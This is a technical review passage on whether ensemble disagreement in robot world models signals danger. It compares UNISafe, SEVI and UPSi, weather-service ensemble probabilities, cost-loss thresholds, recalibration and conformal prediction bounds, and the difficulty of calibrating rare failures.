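Wang attributes the increase under the disagreement penalty to where the models disagree. A moving obstacle's next position is fairly easy to predict once the lidar has detected it, so the models agree near it. They disagree more in open areas where they have little data. On this account, the penalty pushes the robot out of open space and into the gaps between obstacles.

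The paper's own figures support this only weakly. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was −0.06 near moving obstacles, 0.21 near fixed ones and 0.11 overall. Wang calls disagreement "anti-correlated with safety" in this setting, but with that overall correlation and an AUC of 0.60, it was a very weak sign of danger and nearly useless around moving obstacles. The penalty could also have raised collisions by sending the robot on detours that gave the moving obstacles more time to hit it.

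The penalty may not have raised collisions at all. If the episodes with and without it were separate samples, the increase of 8 percentage points would be about 1.75 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. But Wang used the same 200 starting layouts in every condition, which allows a more sensitive paired test. There were 52 collisions without the penalty and 68 with it, so the increase would be significant in that test if no more than 66 of the 200 episodes had different outcomes in the two conditions. The only paired test Wang reports for these results instead compares the disagreement penalty with the collision predictor. Those collided in 34% and 14% of episodes, a very clear difference (p < 0.0001).

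A safer conclusion is that the penalty didn't help. If we treat the samples as separate, the 95% interval for its effect runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 17. The 26% baseline also doesn't match the collision rates the paper gives elsewhere, which are 38% for a three-member ensemble and 12–18% for three single models, so it is hard to tell how the two sets of results fit together.

The comparison also favours the other three risk terms. With $\lambda$ at zero, the planner's cost includes no penalty for approaching obstacles. Clearance supplies that missing information from the obstacles' current positions, and its AUC of 1.00 is almost guaranteed because a collision is defined as getting too close. The experiment is good evidence that disagreement can't replace an estimate of harm in this arena, but it doesn't test whether disagreement adds anything to such an estimate.

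Wang limits the claim to settings where the agent can't observe everything that matters and the cost jumps, as it does at a collision. Wang writes that penalties on uncertainty "behave more sensibly" where the agent sees the full state and the motion is smooth. Wang did not test robots that rely on cameras.

The paper recommends comparing a signal with real outcomes on held-out data before using it as a penalty, and rejecting it if its AUC is below 0.65. Disagreement would have failed this check. A developer should run the check on the actions the planner chooses as well as on ordinary ones.

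### Errors that don't change the outcome

The same paper has evidence on whether large prediction errors lead to harm. Wang trained one of the single models on 25 to 400 recorded episodes. The squared error of its ten-step predictions fell by a factor of 3.4, but the collision rate fell only from 16% to 14%. If the planner's cost function ignored obstacles in this test as well, better predictions were unlikely to prevent collisions.

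Wang's explanation is that some errors affect every candidate plan alike. For example, if a model predicts that every route will end 0.5 m closer to the goal than it does, the planner still picks the right route. The same error can make a safety filter fail, because the filter compares a prediction with a fixed limit. A robot that stops 0.5 m later than predicted may hit the barrier, even if it ranked its braking options correctly.

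Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) found a similarly loose connection between prediction error and failure while demonstrating *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for testing world models. They ran two latent world models on the block-pushing task PushT, with 256 attempts in each of four increasingly unfamiliar settings. Prediction error was larger in the less familiar settings. But within each setting, the errors on successful and failed attempts largely overlapped, so the size of the error was a poor guide to whether a plan would work. Maes and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs cause most of the failures, regardless of the size of the error.

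This is evidence about success, not harm, since nothing breaks when the block misses its target. An average squared error also counts mistakes about features that don't matter to the task. An error measured only on the block's position might have separated successes from failures better.

### A robot whose failures looked unusual

The strongest evidence that uncertainty can indicate danger comes from the two-armed robot. A technician more than 7,000 miles away controls it as it plugs and unplugs cables in a data centre, and its main failure is dropping a cable. Ward and colleagues trained a single world model only on recordings of normal runs. The model uses recent images, joint positions and actions to predict a distribution over compressed versions of the next images. The warning signal is the average standard deviation of that distribution, so it measures the uncertainty in one model's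 predictions, not disagreement among several models.

Ward and colleagues used normal runs to set a limit on the smoothed uncertainty, then flagged any run that exceeded it. On average across 32 choices of the runs used to set the limit, this method flagged 95.1% of failed runs and passed 87.9% of normal ones. Using the model's prediction error, measured after each step, flagged only 87.5% of the failures. They think this is because a single prediction can be right by luck even in an unfamiliar situation.

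These percentages come from nine failed runs and seven normal ones. They also measure detection over a whole run, so an alarm that sounded only after the cable fell would count as a success. In the one failure the paper describes in detail, uncertainty rose sharply while the grippers still held the cable.

Uncertainty probably worked well here because failures were departures from a routine. The model learned only from successful runs, so failing runs were unlike its training data. In Wang's arena, approaching an obstacle is an ordinary event that the models predict well. Uncertainty could also fail to warn of accidents if an agent's training data include many of them, because its models would learn to predict them confidently.

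Unfamiliar situations can also be harmless. In a simulated version of PushT, the uncertainty of Ward and colleagues' model generally rose when they reduced the friction on the block or changed its colour. They acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new background colour, may set off false alarms.

### Using uncertainty alongside an estimate of harm

The method that Cao and Bansal tested as UNISafe doesn't rely on disagreement alone. Its developers, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, combine it with a classifier that has learned to recognise failures. The safety margin of a predicted state is

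$$\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the classifier's score for the latent state $z$, and a negative score indicates a failure. The ensemble's disagreement is $u$, its limit is $\epsilon$, and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the classifier labels the state a failure or if disagreement exceeds the limit, and the filter is meant to keep the robot away from both kinds of state.

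An example from the same paper shows why a classifier alone isn't enough. A simulated car's world model was trained without recordings of the car entering one of two dangerous areas. When the car drove into that area in a rollout, the model predicted an image of the car in a safe place elsewhere. A classifier given that image would label it safe. The hope is that the models will disagree about such an unfamiliar step.

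Seo and colleagues tested the full filter on three camera-based tasks, in simulation and on a real robot arm. They found that it prevented failures effectively, even though the world models had learned from recordings that covered only part of what could go wrong.

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) separated the two signals more fully. Their network estimates the chance that an action will lead to an unsafe event, such as a dropped part or excessive force, and how uncertain that estimate is. If either signal exceeds its limit, a recovery policy takes over. They tested this while robots learned two simulated tasks and one real task, inserting a USB connector. The table shows the average number of unsafe events in each task, summed over the three tasks. The figure for uncertainty alone is calculated from the reduction the paper reports.

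| What triggers the recovery policy | Unsafe events | Change from no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 776 | |
| Uncertainty alone | about 695 | −10% |
| Estimated harm alone | 626 | −19% |
| Either one | 479 | −38% |

Uncertainty was the weaker signal by itself, but using it alongside estimated harm helped a lot. Part of the gain may come from intervening more often, since a second trigger can only add interventions in any given situation. But the extra caution didn't stop the robot from learning. By the end of training, it inserted the connector 83% of the time with both signals, compared with 66% with estimated harm alone.

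Shithil and Liu measured uncertainty in the estimate of harm, whereas Wang and Seo and colleagues measured disagreement about the next state. Uncertainty about harm is more closely related to danger, because a network's prediction of where a ball will roll can be uncertain even when its prediction that the ball will do no damage is not.

### Counting the members that predict harm

Weather services have a more direct way to get from an ensemble to danger. They define the hazard, such as a river rising above a certain level, and count the members in which it occurs. With $M$ members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and a set $H$ of harmful outcomes, the estimated probability is

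$$\hat p=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[x_m\in H]$$

According to EUMeTrain training slides, if an ensemble is well calibrated and 25% of its members exceed a threshold, there is a 25% chance that the threshold will be exceeded. An underdispersed ensemble gives the wrong probability, though forecasters can correct it using past records.

The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) notifies the authorities responsible for a river when the total forecast probability of exceeding the five-year flood level, which the river reaches about once in five years on average, is at least 50% and the flood is forecast to start between two and seven days ahead. EFAS would still send the notification if every member of the forecast ensemble predicted the same severe flood, making the spread zero, but would send nothing if the members disagreed widely and all stayed below the flood level.

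The 50% cut-off is a choice, and services can test alternatives against what happened. In an evaluation of flash-flood forecasts, ECMWF describes trying probability thresholds from 0 to 100% in steps of 10% and comparing the resulting warnings with observations.

### How small a chance is worth acting on?

The right threshold depends on what is at stake. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a user who can pay a cost $C$ for protection or risk a loss $L$. With protection, the user pays $C$ whatever happens. Without it, the average loss is $pL$, where $p$ is the probability of the hazard. Protection is therefore worth paying for when

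$$pL > C\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose that 5 of 51 members predict the hazard, a probability of 9.8%, and that protection costs 1 while the loss would be 20. Protection is worth buying when the probability exceeds the cost-loss ratio, which is 1/20, or 5%. Doing nothing would cost 1.96 on average, so the user should pay for protection, although 46 members predict no harm. Three members predicting the hazard would have been enough to justify it. If the cost-loss ratio were 1/10, the threshold would be 10%, and the same forecast would fall just short of it.

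The loss need not be financial, but it must be expressed as a number. For robots the ratio $C/L$ is often low, because a robot can usually retry an unfinished task, while a collision may do permanent damage. The rule also assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction $f$, the threshold rises to $C/(fL)$. A late warning can therefore be useless even if its probability is right, because it may leave time to prevent only a small part of the loss.

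Palmer and Richardson measured how much ensembles help with such decisions, using forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014. The ensemble was more valuable than ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast at every cost-loss ratio. At low ratios the single forecast had no value, and users would have done better to rely on how often it usually rains that much. A single forecast can't provide the small probabilities that matter when an accident would be far worse than taking a precaution.

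Users with low ratios also need larger ensembles. Richardson explains in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* that a standard score for probability forecasts hardly improves beyond 30–50 members, but substantially larger ensembles can bring these users significant gains. If the true chance of a collision is 10% and the threshold for taking precautions is 5%, a perfect five-member ensemble shows no collision 59% of the time, in which case the robot takes no precaution. In a perfect 51-member ensemble, at least three members must predict a collision to reach the threshold, and fewer than three do so only about 10% of the time.

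The robot has to stop before a barrier 2.0 m away. Suppose a collision is 20 times as bad as the delay from choosing a safer way to brake. None of the five models predicts a collision for action A or action B, so counting gives each a collision probability of zero, and the robot accepts both. This removes the false alarm about B, which the spread-based rule rejected. But A still hits the barrier on the wet floor, because a count can't include an outcome that no model predicts.

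A smooth curve fitted to the predictions can estimate chances between 0 and 20%. If the five predictions are random draws from a normal distribution of outcomes, the standard small-sample formula gives A about a 1.3% chance of passing the barrier and B about a 10% chance. With a threshold of 5%, the robot now rejects B and accepts A, as it did when it used spread. The decision on B depends on the shape of the distribution beyond the most pessimistic prediction, which can't be determined from five predictions.

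Assessing action A requires a model that allows for wet floors. The sixth model from earlier assumes 80% of normal grip and predicts that the robot will stop at 2.1 m if it takes A, which would be a collision. With this model included, one member in six (17%) predicts a collision, so the robot rejects A. It accepts B, for which no member predicts a collision.

Weighting all the models equally gives a wet floor a one-in-six probability, which is probably too high. If 2% of floors are wet, the sixth model should get 2% of the weight. The robot should then reject A only if a collision would be more than 50 times as bad as the delay.

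## Can spread be turned into an alarm with a known error rate?

For action A, the five models predict a stop at 1.70 m on average, with a spread of 0.08 m. If errors follow a normal distribution of that width, the chance of passing the barrier at 2.0 m is about 1 in 11,000. If errors are typically three times the spread, it is about 1 in 9. When a collision is 20 times as bad as a delay, the cost-loss rule puts the threshold at 5%, so the robot should accept A in the first case and reject it in the second. The predictions are identical, and only a record of past errors can show which case applies. (The 1.3% that the small-sample formula gave for A allows for having only five members, but not for errors that they share.)

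### Recalibrating the model

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued early on that agents need calibrated world models. If $F$ is the model's cumulative distribution for an outcome $Y$, calibration means that

$$P\big(Y\le F^{-1}(p)\big)=p\quad\text{for every } p$$

If a model is calibrated, 80% of outcomes should fall below its predicted 80th percentiles. The calibration procedure adds one step to ordinary training. The agent collects data and trains its model on one part of them. On the other part, it compares the model's predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies and fits a function $R$ that maps the predictions to the frequencies. It then plans with the recalibrated model $R(F)$ instead of the original model $F$, and repeats the process after each round of new data.

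In the braking example, the model puts 99.99% of its probability below 2.0 m. If errors are three times the spread, only about 89% of outcomes fall below the model's 99.99% points. $R$ then replaces 99.99% with 89%, and the chance of a collision becomes 11%.

On half-cheetah, recalibration matched the best earlier results with half as much data as PETS needed. In a simpler task, where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, it raised the total reward on one real dataset from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200. It made no clear difference on two artificial datasets that already met the algorithm's assumptions. All of these tests measured reward, and none measured accidents.

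Like EMOS, recalibration corrects the average over past cases. A single $R$ would therefore be wrong for RWM-U at most horizons, because RWM-U's spread needs a larger correction the further ahead the model predicts. Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the right average value for a policy. But an agent that changes its policy encounters different situations, and the old $R$ may be wrong for them.

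### Split conformal prediction

Recalibration becomes exact only with unlimited data. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee from a limited number of cases. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the standard "split" version, which for a braking robot could work like this:

1. Set aside $n$ recorded stops that the models did not train on.
2. Give each stop a score $S_i=(y_i-\bar\mu_i)/s_i$, which is the error in units of spread and is positive when the robot stopped late.
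3. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the one with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ from the bottom, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new action, take $\bar\mu+q\,s$ as the furthest point the robot might reach.

The guarantee is then

$$P\big(y\le \bar\mu+q\,s\big)\;\ge\;1-\alpha$$

The bound requires the new stop to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, as the weather is with the members of a perfect ensemble. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank, so it exceeds $q$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The errors don't have to be normally distributed, and the spread doesn't have to be the right size. If the spread is a poor guide to the error, the bound is still valid but less useful.

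With 99 recorded stops and $\alpha$ at 5%, $q$ is the 95th smallest score. The table shows roughly what the robot would conclude.

| Recorded errors | $q$ | Bound for A | Bound for B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the spread | 1.6 | 1.83 m | 1.97 m | Accept both |
| Three times the spread | 4.9 | 2.09 m | 3.5 m | Reject both |

Rejecting B may well be a false alarm. If the spread is too small for actions like A but correct for actions like B, a single $q$ also applies the correction for A to B.

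The guarantee also covers only the average over all situations. Suppose 3% of floors are wet and the robot exceeds the bound on every one of them. If it also exceeds the bound on 2% of dry floors, the overall miss rate is still about 5%, as guaranteed.

### Adjusting the bound as the robot goes

Exchangeability fails when the surroundings change. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced, replaces the fixed $\alpha$ in the formula for $q$ with a value $\alpha_t$ that changes after every step:

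$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the bound and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size instead of a discount factor. With a target $\alpha$ of 10% and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens later bounds. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. The value $\alpha_t$ can't drift far below 0, because the bound then becomes infinite and can't be missed, or far above 1, because every outcome then counts as a miss. After $T$ steps,

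$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\;\le\;\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

If $\alpha_1$ is also 10%, the right side is $181/T$, so the miss rate is within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within 1.8 points after 10,000. At 15 steps per second, 10,000 steps take about 11 minutes.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes because, as *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains, it depends only on the update rule and on bounds that widen and narrow with $\alpha_t$. For the same reason, it doesn't limit the chance of a miss at any single step. A method that gives an infinite bound on nine steps and an impossible one on the tenth has a miss rate of exactly 10% but no predictive value. A robot's bounds could also meet the 10% target by holding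 on 9,000 steps in open space and failing on all 1,000 steps near obstacles.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a guarantee over shorter periods and drops three assumptions behind an earlier result, including that the size of the shift is known. It says none of the three can reasonably be expected to hold in practice. But this guarantee is also an average over a stretch of steps.

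Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. It kept close to its target throughout, while a fixed $\alpha$ failed clearly on four of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. A forecaster of share prices can widen the bound the day after a miss, but a robot whose first miss is a collision may be unable to continue.

Cao and Bansal's filter uses this update to set its search distance, up to a fixed maximum, and they prove a bound on how often the model's error exceeds that distance. With the settings for their robot arm, there is at least a 75% chance that the error exceeds it on no more than a fraction $0.45 + 17/T$ of steps. This bound is too weak to explain how well the filter worked on the arm, so the evidence for the filter comes from the experiments.

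### UNISafe: a limit on disagreement

In UNISafe, Seo and colleagues apply conformal prediction to disagreement. They train a latent world model and a classifier that recognises failures, then freeze the world model and train five small networks (ten for a simulated car) to predict its next latent state. Each network predicts a mean and a variance. Training several full world models would take far more computation, and they found it less reliable. They acknowledge that the separate networks may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

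The measure of disagreement, the Jensen–Rényi divergence, is the entropy of the members' averaged distribution minus the members' average entropy:

$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(f_k)$$

If all $K$ members predict the same distribution, the two terms cancel, however noisy that distribution is. For two members that predict the same noise $\sigma$ and have means a distance $\Delta$ apart, the version that Seo and colleagues use reduces to

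$$u=\log 2-\log\!\big(1+e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}\big)$$

$u$ measures disagreement relative to the predicted noise. A gap of 0.1 m between the members' predictions raises $u$ a lot if they predict 0.02 m of noise, but very little if they predict 0.5 m. Overestimating the noise would hide disagreement. $u$ also can't exceed $\log K$, so large and enormous disagreements get nearly the same value.

The limit $\epsilon$ on $u$ comes from recorded runs that the models did not train on. Steps within a run depend on one another, so each whole run counts as one case. Its score is a high quantile of $u$ over its steps, such as the value that 90% of them stay below. Sorting the runs' scores and picking a rank, as in the braking example, gives $\epsilon$. The guarantee for a new run from the same source is

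$$P\big(\text{at least a share } 1-\alpha_{\text{trans}} \text{ of its steps have } u\le\epsilon\big)\;\ge\;1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$$

Seo and colleagues used 30 runs and set both rates at 10% for a robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga. The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of 30 runs, and about one set in 20 would give a limit that covers less than 80% of new runs.

Finally, the filter looks ahead. Inside the world model, it learns a value for each state, which is the worst safety margin that the robot would meet if it acted as safely as possible from there on:

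$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\text{margin}(z),\;\max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the state that follows action $a$, and the margin combines the classifier's score with the limit on $u$, as before. When a proposed action leads to a state with too low a value, the filter replaces it with the safest action it has learned. It can therefore act several steps before the robot reaches the limit.

### What UNISafe achieved

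In a test with the simulated car, the training data contained no failures, so every unsafe state was also unfamiliar. With the conformal limit, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the limit by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of the unsafe states. The limit therefore has to be set with care, but the test was built so that unfamiliar states and dangerous states were nearly the same.

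A harder task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives percentages over 1,000 simulated starts.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Known failures and variance of the members' predictions | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |
| Known failures and divergence | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |

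Adding either measure of disagreement prevented many failures that the classifier missed. The plain variance had slightly fewer failures than the divergence, but the difference could be due to chance. The variance also left many more runs unfinished. Of the runs that finished, 25% failed with the variance and 22% with the divergence.

The last column shows that the conformal guarantee is a poor guide to how the whole filter behaves. The limit on $u$ should flag at most 5% of steps in at least 95% of familiar runs, yet the filter replaced 38% of actions. Some of these replacements were justified, since 41% of runs failed without a filter. The filter also intervenes before $u$ reaches the limit, and its own actions can lead to states that are rare in the recordings.

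On the real arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded runs in which the Jenga tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the filter that covered only recorded kinds of failure, and in 8% with UNISafe. This is strong evidence that disagreement helped on this task. Because there were only 50 runs, UNISafe's true collapse rate could be as high as 19%.

### A filter that plans a safe way out

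A predictive safety filter accepts an action only if it can find a plan that begins close to it and ends somewhere safe. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, build one, UPSi, on an ensemble of the PETS type. At each step, it searches for the plan whose first action is closest to the proposed one, under three conditions:

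- Every state the robot might reach has to respect the safety limits.
- The plan has to end in a region where a known controller can keep the robot safe.
- The ensemble has to be certain enough at every step of the plan.

For a single quantity with noise variance $\sigma_A^2$ and disagreement variance $\sigma_E^2$, the last condition is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}\;\ge\;\xi$$

When $\xi$ is 0.9, the members' standard deviation can be at most a third of the noise. To find the states the robot might reach, UPSi surrounds the predicted path with a region that grows at each step to allow for noise and approximation errors.

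Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that this region contains every state the real system can reach, provided that the predicted noise is at least as large as the real noise, the dynamics are smooth, and the model's bias is negligible wherever the ensemble is certain. The last assumption rules out shared error, which is where a warning based on disagreement is weakest. On the wet floor, the members may agree closely enough on action A to pass the certainty condition even though they share an error. The region would then surround a predicted stop at 1.70 m, and the proof wouldn't apply.

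For a simulated cart balancing a pole, the region contained the paths of 100,000 simulated runs. The model was very accurate in this test, and Frauenknecht and colleagues assumed known bounds on noise and smoothness.

They then tested a simpler version that needs less knowledge of the system, though they state that the simplifications break the formal guarantees. With this version, agents broke safety limits substantially less often during training than with an earlier ensemble-based filter, and they learned their tasks about as well as without a filter. The table shows how often each filter found no acceptable plan during training and how long UPSi took to search.

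| Simulated task | No plan found, earlier filter | No plan found, UPSi | UPSi's search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.56% | 0.04% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Cart and pole | 7.15% | 0.75% | 0.27–1.7 s |
| Drone | 0.65% | 0.42% | 10–26 s |

A real drone can't wait ten seconds for each action. If UPSi finds no new plan, it continues with the last one, and when that plan runs out, it allows the agent's own action. Frauenknecht and colleagues chose UPSi's settings by trying many combinations. For the drone, the best combination used a region covering only 40% of the predicted distribution. UPSi made exploration safer, but the test doesn't give it a known error rate.

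### Detecting the unfamiliar is not preventing harm

UNISafe's guarantee limits how often the alarm sounds in familiar runs, but not how often it fails to sound before an accident. Suppose a robot takes 10,000 familiar actions and 20 harmful ones. A 5% limit allows about 500 false alarms, whether the alarm catches all 20 harmful actions or none. On the slippery patch, UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its conformal limit until the car crashed.

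Seo and colleagues say their guarantee covers one component, the detection of unfamiliar predictions, and note that a familiar prediction can still be wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that a model's accuracy alone can't establish safety. In their example, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path, and a delay in carrying out its actions then leaves too little time to stop.

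Conformal prediction could instead limit how often the alarm misses an accident, if the developers calibrated it on accidents, which they could stage in a simulator. They would record the alarm score before each of $n$ accidents and set the threshold just below the lowest score. If a new accident is exchangeable with these, the alarm would miss it with probability at most $1/(n+1)$, so guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% takes 19 accidents. But the guarantee wouldn't extend to a new kind of accident, and if disagreement was very low before even one recorded accident, the threshold would be so low that the alarm would sound almost constantly.

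### Planning and filtering change the cases

A planner doesn't pick actions at random, so its choices aren't exchangeable with ordinary recorded actions. In the earlier calculation with 50 equally good candidates, the true value of the chosen action fell below a valid 95% interval 72% of the time. The remedy, as with testing spread, is to use only actions that the planner chose.

Adding a filter changes the cases again, because it blocks some actions and substitutes others, which leads the robot into different states. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their own guarantee can fail for this reason if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions. The problem is circular because the limit should be set using data collected with the filter running, but the filter's behavior depends on the limit. One way to avoid this is to keep the planner, filter and limit unchanged while running the whole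 system on fresh trials and counting the accidents. This measures harm directly and needs no assumption about spread, but the result applies only to that version of the system in conditions like those of the trials.

### Why rare disasters are hard to calibrate

Suppose such a test has $n$ independent trials and no failures. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

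$$(1-p)^n=0.05\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, no failures in 300 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, because a system with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. A single failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Confirming the 1 in 11,000 figure for action A would take about 33,000 similar stops without a collision. Consecutive steps of one run don't count as separate trials, so 30 runs of 500 steps are closer to 30 trials than to 15,000.

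Conformal prediction also needs many stops to guarantee a low miss rate. The largest of $n$ scores bounds the next one with probability $n/(n+1)$, so 99 stops can support a miss rate of 1% at best. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 needs 9,999 stops. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, and the only valid bound is infinite.

Fitting a curve to the ordinary errors gives a finite answer, but that answer depends on the curve's shape where there are no data. If one floor in a thousand is wet, there is a 74% chance that 300 test stops will include no wet floor, and the robot's slides on dry floors can't be used to work out how far it slides on a wet one. Even weather services, with far longer records, have this problem. The EMOS correction gave ECMWF's ensemble the right average spread but made it predict far too many heat records.

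Developers can test wet floors deliberately instead of waiting for them. Three hundred safe stops on wet floors would put the failure rate there below about 1%. If one floor in a thousand is wet, wet floors would add at most about 1 in 100,000 to the risk per stop. This works only for hazards the developers have thought of, and it requires a good estimate of how common each one is.

### The cost of stopping too often

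A low false alarm rate per step can still mean many alarms. Up to 10% of the steps in a familiar run can exceed the Jenga limit. At 15 steps per second, that could mean one or two alarms every second.

False alarms can also lead to more false alarms. This helps explain UNISafe's stalls in the vase task, where Cao and Bansal found that it often moved the arm into states that it also flagged as unfamiliar. Their own filter also left more runs unfinished under disturbances. They note that the original policy had never learned to resume after an interruption, so training it to do so might let it finish some of these runs. They also argue that an unfinished run is less serious than a failure, because the robot can continue afterwards.

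Seo and colleagues also propose halting and asking a person for help when even the safest action has an uncertain outcome. In the Jenga task, the arm kept working when the target block had a new colour, but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

How much stopping is acceptable depends on how bad a failure is. In the block-pulling task, using the variance instead of the divergence led to 2 fewer failures and 20 more unfinished runs per 100. If those differences are real, the variance is the better choice only when a failure is more than 10 times as bad as an unfinished run. This assumes that stopping is safe, as it is for an arm beside a stack of blocks but not for a car on a motorway.
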